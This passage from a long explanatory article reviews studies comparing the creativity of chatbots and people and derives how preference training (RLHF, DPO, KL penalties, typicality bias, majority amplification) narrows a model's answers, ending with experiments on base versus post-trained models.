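Psychologists disagree about how well these tests measure creativity even in people. Zhuo and colleagues cite evidence that people who do well on them achieve more in real creative work. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi say in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) that the link between the tests and creativity is unproven for both people and AI.

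The Divergent Association Task is especially easy to do well on without being creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares language models with two simple programs that aren't creative in any ordinary sense. One picks random words from a dictionary, and the other is designed to exploit the scoring. A list of ten random nouns is likely to be quite diverse. The scoring doesn't measure whether the words are useful for anything, so the test covers only the newness half of originality.

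The models may also have been trained on the tests. The Alternate Uses Task is decades old, and the public internet contains many answers to it, along with explanations of how to score them. A model could reproduce someone else's clever use for a brick and get full credit for originality. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the models' leads on classic tests as upper limits and recommend writing new test items after a model's training has ended.

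The scoring program for the Divergent Association Task also rates each list separately, so it cannot penalise repetition between lists. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists.

### Single answers and whole groups of answers

Emily Wenger, a computer engineer, and Yoed Kenett, a cognitive neuroscientist, tested this directly by comparing groups of answers from models with groups of answers from people. According to Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, they tested 22 models and more than 100 people recruited through a website that pays research volunteers. Both groups did the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task and Forward Flow, in which participants start from a given word, write the next word that comes to mind, and continue from each new word for up to 20 words. A chain might run from fire to candle,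 wax, hair, comb, honey and bee.

A single answer from a model was usually about as creative as the average person's, or more so, according to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*. But the models' answers resembled each other far more than the people's did, even when Wenger and Kenett controlled for the main factors that might have distorted the comparison.

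This comparison provides the human baseline that the study of repeated metaphors lacked. People answered the same questions and varied more, so it is much harder to argue that the questions alone cause the sameness. The chatbot answers also came from many different models, so the problem isn't limited to asking one model repeatedly.

Wenger and Kenett report in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) that a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) asking for more creativity made chatbots' answers slightly more varied, but people's answers still varied more. Raising the temperature also increased variety, but the answers soon turned into gibberish.

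The participants were ordinary people rather than specialists. Experts in one field share training, textbooks and professional habits, so a hundred German personnel managers might agree more about a question in their field than a hundred strangers agree about the uses of a fork. The difference between models and people could therefore be smaller in professional advice than in these tests, or larger if the experts have learned from very different cases.

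These results may explain why users' judgments differ from test scores. A test compares one answer with the average person's, and the chatbot does well. A regular user reads hundreds of answers, and a teacher might mark 30 essays, so both notice what the answers have in common.

### Stories by forum writers and by models

Tutone and colleagues made a similar comparison with stories. They took 100 from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short fiction in response to suggestions, and had five recent models write another 100. Human readers rated each story for creativity and ten related qualities on a five-point scale, without knowing where it came from.

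The readers' scores for the two groups did not differ significantly for creativity, originality or surprise. The models' stories averaged 3.27 for creativity and 3.18 for originality, compared with 3.16 and 3.13 for the forum stories. The forum stories scored slightly higher for surprise, at 3.20 compared with 3.07. The models' stories did score significantly higher for elaboration, meaning the amount of detail, and, oddly, for authenticity.

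This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that human-written stories were far more surprising. But that study used older models, and its measure captured repetition across many continuations, which readers rating one story at a time could not see.

Forum writers are mostly amateurs, so matching them is a much lower standard than matching professional authors. Both groups' ratings were close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that neither set of stories impressed the readers much. Huang and colleagues describe other research in which models came close to human writing but did not equal it in haiku, story synopses and very short fiction. In another study, people who retold a story added more new material than ChatGPT did. Models thus tend to do less well at writing than at listing ideas, at least in the studies the review covers.

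### People working with a chatbot

Many people use a chatbot to help with their work rather than to do it for them. The best-known study of this is by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024). According to Duke University's summary, writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than writers who worked alone, but their stories were more similar to each other.

Writers working alone may be the wrong comparison, because a partner could be expected to help. Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues at Pennsylvania State University therefore compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people each working with an AI chatbot. The partners took turns at the Alternate Uses Task and at writing a story. In *Q&A*, a university interview with Lai and Beaty, McAuliffe (2026) describes the results.

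The people with a chatbot came up with about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 for the human pairs. Their ideas also seemed more original, but that lead disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, because the chatbot's ideas were about 13 words long and a person's about three. The human pairs produced more varied ideas, and this advantage grew as they continued. People's own ideas were also more varied when they worked with another person than when they worked with a chatbot.

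That last result is the most informative because it concerns the chatbot's effect on its user rather than the text it wrote. Lai suggests, as one possible interpretation, that people may have been less engaged when they worked with AI. Another possibility is that the chatbot's suggestions drew people towards similar ideas. Huang and colleagues report related evidence from other experiments, in which people came up with less varied ideas after seeing AI ideas. In one experiment, a model helped with simple tasks but reduced people's creativity on complex ones, because they became fixed on its suggestions.

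Chatbots can still help people who would otherwise work alone. Huang and colleagues also describe a study in which people came up with more creative ideas using ChatGPT than working unaided or searching the web. The benefit was larger for ideas that made small improvements to existing things than for radically new ideas.

### Research ideas on paper

Thinking of uses for a brick takes no expertise, so that task cannot show how chatbots compare with specialists. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang at Stanford University came much closer to showing this by comparing research ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

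In the first study, released in 2024, a group of 49 researchers wrote down ideas for new projects on set topics, such as reducing bias or making models more factual. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, generated ideas on the same topics. 79 reviewers scored the proposals without knowing where they came from, and rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the experts'.

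This result ran against the common complaint that chatbots are unoriginal. But the reviewers were judging only proposals, so they had to guess whether each idea would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that they might just as easily fail and teach nobody anything.

### Research ideas in practice

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out from a topic they had chosen. AI had generated 24 of the ideas and humans 19, and nobody knew which was which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 expert reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews.

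| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | Human ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before researchers carried them out, but lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas fell by 1.05 points on novelty and 1.88 on effectiveness, while the human ideas fell by 0.01 and 0.05.

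The strongest evidence is that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, a difference that was statistically significant on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is much less certain. If every review counts as separate evidence, human ideas scored significantly higher on effectiveness, excitement and overall quality, though not on novelty. But each project had four or five reviews, and these aren't independent because they all reflect how well that project happened to turn out. It is safer to count each idea once, and then none of the final differences is significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse.

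Poor execution is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them than those who carried out human ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113, but they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

### Why an idea can look better than it is

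Some AI ideas relied on plans that were too expensive. The plan for one, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", was to have native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced the human judges in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones. Even without those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

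Most of the fall seems to come from differences in what the reviewers could see. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments and found that reviewers of proposals tended to assume a method would work. Reviewers of finished projects looked at the results and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak experiments. For example, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" turned out to be little better than a basic prompt asking the model to show empathy, which reviewers could not have learned from its name or description.

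The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, since failing doesn't make an idea less original. It may be partly because a finished paper makes the method concrete, so reviewers can see how similar it is to existing ones, which an impressive name and a vague description can hide. The field had also advanced between the two rounds of reviews, but this should have lowered the novelty scores of the human ideas too, and those hardly changed.

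Reviewers can also recognise an old idea only if they have read about it. A proposal that repeats an obscure paper in new words may therefore get a high score for novelty. Plagiarism checkers look for matching text, so detecting this kind of repetition requires searching the earlier literature for the method itself. Blind review protects against prejudice about the source, but not against this error.

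Researchers normally change their ideas as they learn from experiments. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces how this happened in eight real projects. In one, researchers wanted a program to describe tables in words after seeing only a few hundred examples. Their first results led them to conclude that copying facts from a table was easy to learn from so few examples, but writing fluently was not. They therefore kept the copying part of their design and replaced the writing part with an already trained language model. The final idea was good because it drew on these first results, which nobody had at the start.

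Li and Chen also tested whether a judge could recognise such an idea from its text alone. They made 26 pairs, each with an idea that its authors had carried out and a rewritten version that nobody had tested. In ten of the pairs, a judge reading only the final text preferred the untested version. Letting the judge look up related literature did not prevent these mistakes. The sample is small, but the result fits Si and colleagues' finding that ideas' scores before execution were mostly poor predictors of their scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that seemed more exciting before execution tended to seem less exciting afterwards.

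To keep the comparison fair, Si and colleagues let the researchers change experimental details but not the method itself. The study is therefore a good test of the original ideas, but it doesn't show how a researcher could have revised them after seeing the first results.

The human ideas were probably not the experts' best work, since they averaged only 4 out of 10 overall once researchers had carried them out. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, which a researcher can test in three months with little equipment. The results may not apply to other sciences, or to current models, which are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

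### AI in real grant applications

Scientists who used generative AI to help write applications for US government funding tended to propose topics closer to those of recently funded projects, according to *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026). At the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, applications with heavy AI use won funding more often and led to slightly more routine papers.

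The scientists decided for themselves whether to use AI, so AI may not have caused the difference. Those who work on mainstream topics may be more eager to use it. If AI did contribute, the funding results suggest that researchers might accept less distinctive proposals partly because reviewers reward them.

This finding may be compatible with the high novelty scores in the first Stanford study, because a proposal can seem new to a reviewer and still closely resemble hundreds of other proposals. In the Stanford study, the system produced new ideas and experts judged how new they seemed. In the grant study, people used AI to help with applications for their own projects, and the researchers measured how close the topics were to earlier ones.

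### Whether a program can score creativity

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use programs to score creativity instead. Huang and colleagues find that this can work for short answers. On tasks such as listing uses for an object, agreement between some programs based on language models and expert raters is above 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The programs are reliable enough to compare groups in the language they were designed for, but not to judge an individual.

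Stories are much harder to score. Tutone and colleagues compared their human ratings with seven common automatic measures, and most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how far a text derives from existing writing, had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity.

Disagreement among human readers lowers such correlations, but probably not this much. Even if the readers' ratings were as unreliable as the EuroExec experts' rankings, which had a correlation of 0.34, a perfect measure of what those ratings had in common could still reach a correlation of about 0.58, the square root of 0.34.

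Measures based on the probability of words do no better. Perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text's words poorly, had a weak negative correlation with nearly all the human ratings. Readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories, perhaps because they were easier to follow. Xu and colleagues' plot-based measure agreed much better with people's ratings, but their raters judged only surprise.

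A popular alternative is to have a language model grade the stories. Tutone and colleagues tried this with the same 200 stories and five-point scale.

| Average score out of 5 | Forum stories, human readers | Model stories, human readers | Forum stories, model judge | Model stories, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
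| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The model judge gave every model-written story full marks for creativity and originality, so its scores cannot be used to rank those stories on either quality. It also rated the models' stories higher on all 11 qualities, without being told where any story came from. For the forum stories, its ratings of surprise were almost unrelated to the readers' ratings. Its ratings matched people's most closely on elaboration, which partly depends on length and detail, and the stories it rated as more elaborate also tended to get higher creativity ratings from it.

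These results come from one model judging one kind of story, so another model might do better. But they are a good reason to distrust claims about originality in longer writing that are based only on a model's grades. Relying on these grades is riskier when developers use them to improve a chatbot, because selecting for high grades may produce longer, more detailed answers that are no more original.

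Zhuo and colleagues removed invalid answers before scoring the Divergent Association Task, but did not check by hand that every remaining answer was a meaningful word, so an odd or inappropriate word could have raised a model's score.

### What an expert knows about the case

Beaty describes the Alternate Uses Task as something anyone can do, because it requires no expertise. This makes it useful for comparing large numbers of people, but it also removes the main advantage of specialists, whose years of training are not in finding unusual uses for objects like a fork.

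The Stanford studies involved real experts but also left out much of what experts know. Each idea had to make sense to a stranger who would carry it out in three months. A researcher could not easily propose an idea based on a puzzling result from their own lab, on unpublished data, or on knowing which of last year's methods had failed without public notice. Li and Chen's examples suggest that good ideas often begin with this sort of evidence.

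The EuroExec questions drew on the experts' own cases, and the experts did far better on them than the models. But the checklists did not reward new ideas.

A fairer test of the everyday complaint would give an expert and a chatbot the same complete file on a real case. Other specialists would score the answers separately for soundness and originality, without knowing which was which, and the researchers would later check which advice worked. In a second round, the chatbot would get only the short question a typical user would write. Comparing the two rounds could show how much of the expert's lead comes from knowing the facts of the case and how much comes from noticing something in them that others had missed.

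## How preference training favours the familiar answer

Chatbots' answers to the same question are more alike than people's, even when a single chatbot answer is as good as the average person's. Preference training could cause part of this similarity. Little more than basic probability is needed to show that if judges like familiar text only slightly more than unfamiliar text, training can make a chatbot give the familiar answer almost every time.

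### How judges' choices become a score

To turn judges' choices into scores, developers assume that each answer y has a reward, r(y), and that a judge will choose answer a over answer b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here exp(r) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 0.41 gives a 60 to 40 split, because e^0.41 is about 1.5. The scoring model in RLHF, called the reward model, learns the rewards that best fit the judges' choices.

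A chatbot that learned only to get the highest reward would eventually give the top-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question on which 51% of judges prefer one answer and 49% the other. Such a chatbot would never give the second answer. It might also learn to exploit faults in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot drifts away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was after supervised fine-tuning.

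### The objective and its solution

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability that the model in training gives it. Preference training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Both averages are over answers from the model in training. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty and is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

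The best possible model has a simple form:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows very quickly with the answer's reward.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula for p* and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes the p₀ terms cancel, which leaves

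β ln Z − β × average of ln(p(y) / p*(y))

The first term does not depend on the model. The second subtracts β times the KL divergence between the model and p*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the objective is largest when the model equals p*. DPO has the same ideal solution.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

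p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and they keep the odds they had in the reference model, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Ideal training with impartial judges would therefore remove bad answers without changing the relative odds of the good ones. But a good answer that the reference model rarely gives would stay rare compared with the good answers it gives often. And when rewards differ even a little, a small β makes the difference in probability very large.

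### What a preference for familiar text does

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a way of prompting chatbots for more varied answers, but they also offer an explanation of why the answers lack variety. They start from findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. If judges do the same when they compare answers, the reward has two parts:

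r(y) = quality(y) + α ln p₀(y)

The logarithm of the reference probability stands in for familiarity, because a base model gives high probability to what people usually write. α measures how strong the typicality bias is. If α is zero, the judges care only about quality.

The next step is to put this reward into the solution. The factor exp(r(y)/β) now contains exp((α/β) ln p₀(y)), which equals p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p₀(y) already in the formula gives

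p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For equally good answers the last factor is the same, so training simply raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them.

Suppose that a request has four equally good answers, which the reference model gives 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6. The probabilities are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, and the sixth powers of these numbers are 4,096, 729, 64 and 1. They add up to 4,890, so the most familiar answer now has a probability of 4,096/4,890, or about 84%. With α still at 0.5, the result depends heavily on β:

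| Reference model | β = 0.5 (power 2) | β = 0.1 (power 6) | β = 0.01 (power 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53% | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% | under 0.0001% |
| 20% | 13% | 1.3% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.02% | practically 0 |

At a power of 6, the effective number of ideas falls from 3.6 to 1.6. A user who asked 50 times would probably never see the fourth answer, although it is as good as the first.

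The power works like a low temperature, except that it applies to whole answers rather than to one token at a time. It also explains why there are proofs both that the penalty prevents mode collapse and that it causes mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability in the ideal solution. The fourth answer keeps 0.02%, which is too little to make a difference to someone using the chatbot.

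An unfamiliar answer can still win if the judges recognise that it is better. For the fourth answer to become as common as the first at a power of 6, its quality would have to be higher by 0.1 × ln 4,096, or 0.83. Judges with no typicality bias would then choose it over the first answer about 70% of the time. To overcome the bias, an original answer must therefore seem clearly better to the judges than the familiar ones, which is hard when recognising its value takes expertise or an experiment.

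### Testing for the bias in real ratings

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a public set of chatbot responses that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured how predictable each response was by the average log-probability of its tokens under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. If helpfulness ratings depended only on correctness, the more predictable responses would not be rated more helpful.

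More predictable responses tended to get higher ratings. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When one response was more predictable than the other by one standard deviation of the differences between responses, its odds of getting the higher rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, which means it would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%. In a second analysis, the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, which gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

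They also took 2,500 comparisons from each of four datasets, including one with judgements by GPT-4 instead of people, and checked how often five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. The rates ranged from about 52 to 62%. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't match the answers for quality, and a good answer may be more predictable simply because it is well written.

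The same objection applies to a lesser extent to the main test. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and the clearer one may be both more helpful and easier to predict. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. The test is good evidence that judges reward predictable text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason.

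The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for the power, because the test measures log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 seems to imply a power of 6.7. But for a 100-token answer, α has to be divided by 100 to apply to the whole answer's log-probability, which gives a power of about 1.06.

The effect can still be large. The log-probabilities of long answers differ by far more than those of short ones, so a power only slightly above 1 can greatly change their odds. The HelpSteer result implies that a response one standard deviation more predictable gets an extra reward of about 0.35, the natural logarithm of 1.42. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives 3.5, so a bias that lets the more predictable response win 59% of comparisons would multiply its odds in the trained model by e^3.5, or about 33.

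The ratings don't show how much of this preference is for familiar ideas rather than familiar wording. The log-probability of a text depends on its wording, and someone can state an unusual idea in ordinary sentences. A judge who prefers smooth prose might then choose the unusual idea over a common one written awkwardly. The derivation therefore explains why a chatbot keeps giving the river metaphor only if judges, or the reward model, also prefer the idea behind the metaphor.

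### The same bias in programs that judge

Separate evidence suggests that reward models learn a preference for the familiar. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models tended to overvalue frequent tokens, though one model's highest-scoring answers included the rare word "sonder" along with "love" and "wonder". Because the test covers only one-word answers, it gives evidence of the bias but doesn't measure its effect on advice or stories.

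AI judges seem to have little preference for predictable stories. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether training that makes a model's own writing more predictable also makes it favour predictable writing as a judge. They took two families of small open models at successive stages of training and had each model judge 200 pairs of very short stories by the other family. When asked which story was better, one family's base model leaned slightly towards the more predictable one, by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair, while the other family's base model did not. Further training hardly changed this. The best estimates put any increase in a judge's lean below one point, but the researchers used only ten story prompts and couldn't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

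This suggests that using such a model as the judge wouldn't add much typicality bias. But when the researchers asked which story was "more creative", the trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. Asking a small AI judge to reward creativity could therefore make a chatbot's answers less predictable without making them more original.

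None of these tests gives evidence that safety tuning makes answers less original. The people who rated the HelpSteer responses were judging correctness and helpfulness, and the derivation doesn't refer to harm. If judges in safety comparisons prefer cautious answers, the same formula would amplify caution, but these researchers didn't test that prediction. Christian and colleagues came closest, finding that reward models gave low scores to the names of some ethnic, religious and sexual groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful output. That would be a serious fault, but a different one from preferring familiar ideas.

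### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Judges don't have to prefer familiar text for training to narrow a chatbot's answers. It is enough that they disagree. Slocum and colleagues consider a population of judges in which a share q prefers answer a and the rest prefer answer b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will give the two answers rewards that differ by ln(q/(1 − q)). Putting this into the solution gives

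p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

Training thus raises the odds among the judges to the power 1/β, which is 10 when β is 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and the judges split 60 to 40, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. If the judges split 80 to 20, it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

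Even the 51 to 49 split in Xiao and colleagues' example becomes 60 to 40 when β is 0.1 and 98 to 2 when β is 0.01. The split would stay the same only if β were 1, at least ten times the usual value.

In principle, preference training can make an unusual answer common if most judges prefer it. Suppose the reference model gives the minority's preferred answer nine times as often as the majority's. With a 60 to 40 split among judges and a β of 0.1, the majority's answer still has a probability of more than 86% after training. But training works against originality when specialists are a minority of the judges, as they often are. If 40% of the judges know a field well enough to see the point of an unexpected answer and the other 60% prefer the standard one, training will nearly eliminate the unexpected answer.

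Slocum and colleagues give the example of a difficult geometry problem. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will solve this problem. A model trained in the usual way may try constructions every time and fail, while a model that still used both approaches would eventually succeed.

Some of this amplification is useful. In the experiments' preference data, judges disagreed about 37% of the time, and much of that was probably error rather than a difference in taste. If 60% of judges choose the correct answer and 40% choose a wrong one by mistake, a chatbot should nearly always give the correct one. But the mathematics is the same for both kinds of disagreement, so a developer can't use amplification to remove errors without also removing minority tastes.

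Better data wouldn't solve the problem, because more comparisons would only measure the same taste more exactly. Xiao and colleagues (2024) show that the effect, which they call "preference collapse", remains even if the reward model represents the judges perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that typicality bias can also survive a perfect estimate of the judges' preferences.

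### Collapse without biased judges

In the account so far, equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Sinha, Elango and Liu argue that these odds shift in practice, because maximising the average reward makes common answers more common even when the judges are impartial. They leave out the penalty and look at how the probabilities change during training.

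Imagine that the model stores a number z for each answer and gives that answer with a probability proportional to exp(z). Each training step changes every z in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward. For answer i, this works out as pᵢ × aᵢ, where pᵢ is the answer's current probability and aᵢ, its advantage, is its reward minus the average reward. Since ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ, the balance between two answers changes at the rate

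pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

Each update changes an answer's score by an amount proportional to the answer's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A and B are both good and earn a reward of 1, while C is bad and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and B's at only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A pulls further ahead of B although they are equally good, and as A's probability grows, so does its share of the next update.

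Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple program that moves around a grid containing four equally rewarding regions. After standard training, it went mostly to one of them. The researchers conclude that collapse is unavoidable even when all rewards are equal, but their formula doesn't quite support that. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities stop changing. For collapse to happen, some answers must be worse, like C in the example, or something else must disturb the balance.

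Random sampling can narrow the range of correct answers a model gives, according to Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. They prove that the objective doesn't favour any correct answer over another, so a model that always gives one correct solution gets the same maximum reward as a model that gives a hundred of them equally often. Whether a model collapses onto one solution therefore depends on the training procedure, since the objective allows collapse but doesn't require it.

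That procedure uses a batch of, say, 16 answers from the model rather than exact probabilities, and reinforces the correct ones. A solution that happens to appear more often in the batch gets more reinforcement and becomes more likely to appear in the next one. A solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of batches, so it gets almost no reinforcement and is unlikely to recover as other solutions become more likely. In a small artificial task with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues started the model with equal probabilities, and training still made it settle on one of them arbitrarily. When one answer was more likely at the start, the model settled on that answer.

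In a real chatbot, the early leader will usually be the answer the model already gives most often, so this process also favours familiar answers. The penalty for drifting from the reference model counters this process, because in the ideal solution equally good answers keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. Lochab and colleagues set the penalty to zero throughout, and Sinha and colleagues say that a penalty only opposes the pressure towards familiar answers and needs careful tuning.

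The argument fits mathematics and code best, where many different answers get exactly the same reward. A reward model rarely gives open-ended answers identical scores, so differences in reward probably matter more for them. The feedback loop also depends on the model learning from its own samples. DPO normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so an answer isn't reinforced more just because the model has begun to give it more often.

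### Where real training departs from the mathematics

The formulas for typicality bias and majorities describe a model that has reached the best possible solution. Real training usually stops well before that. Xiao and colleagues say that OpenAI appears to have relied on early stopping to limit the effect, but that this can't remove the bias completely, because training still moves the model towards a narrow target. The 98 to 2 split is therefore what training would produce if it continued long enough, and an actual chatbot may be more varied.

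The derivations also assume that training can change the probability of one answer without affecting any other. In a real model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one can raise or lower the probability of many others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites two such effects in DPO. DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected answers more effectively than it raises that of preferred ones, and some of the probability can move to answers that nobody intended to encourage. These effects could make a chatbot's answers either less or more varied than the formula predicts.

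Zhang and colleagues also simplify by using one model both as the reference and as the measure of familiarity. Their tests used base models to measure familiarity, but the reference is usually a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has narrowed that model's answers, preference training narrows them further, and measuring how much each stage contributes requires testing them separately.

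The reward model may not match the human judges either. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote chatbot answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority view of three people on each pair of answers. Across the five features, the programs disagreed with the people about 39% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the people more than half the time, choosing the vague and jargon-filled versions much more often than people did.

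Small imbalances in the training data seem to be part of the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, for instance, the people who made the original comparisons chose that answer 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The reward model had amplified a weak pattern before any chatbot was trained on its scores, and dividing those scores by a small β would amplify the pattern again.

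This may do more than typicality bias to explain why people complain that chatbots give generic advice. In the study, one vague answer to a question about the benefits of exercise was that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". That is true and almost impossible to object to, and it is very close to what people mean by generic. A chatbot could learn to write like this from a reward model even if the people whose choices trained that model would have preferred something more specific.

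## Experiments on which stage of training narrows the answers

The mathematics of preference training predicts some narrowing, but not how large the effect is in real models or how much other stages contribute. To measure both, researchers ask the same questions of a base model, the chatbot made from it and, when available, the versions in between. Few developers publish these intermediate versions, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

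### Base models and the chatbots made from them

Early studies attributed the narrowing to RLHF. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts, according to a summary in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at 7 billion parameters. Each version wrote 100 customer profiles with a review of an imaginary coffee machine, and 200 continuations of the words "Grace Hopper was". The chat version's profiles were more repetitive, and its accounts of Hopper, a computing pioneer, fell into distinct groups. When Mohammadi steered the chat version away from its usual account, it returned to that account. But the chat version had gone through supervised fine-tuning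 (SFT) as well as RLHF, so comparing it with the base model can't separate their effects.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, came closer to separating the effects of the training stages. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One version was Meta's chatbot. The other three were trained with Tülu 3, a published recipe. The first had only SFT, the second had SFT and then DPO, and the third had the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

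They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each model. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models', or more. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, and people favour it too, so post-training seems to have exaggerated a preference the models had already picked up from human text.

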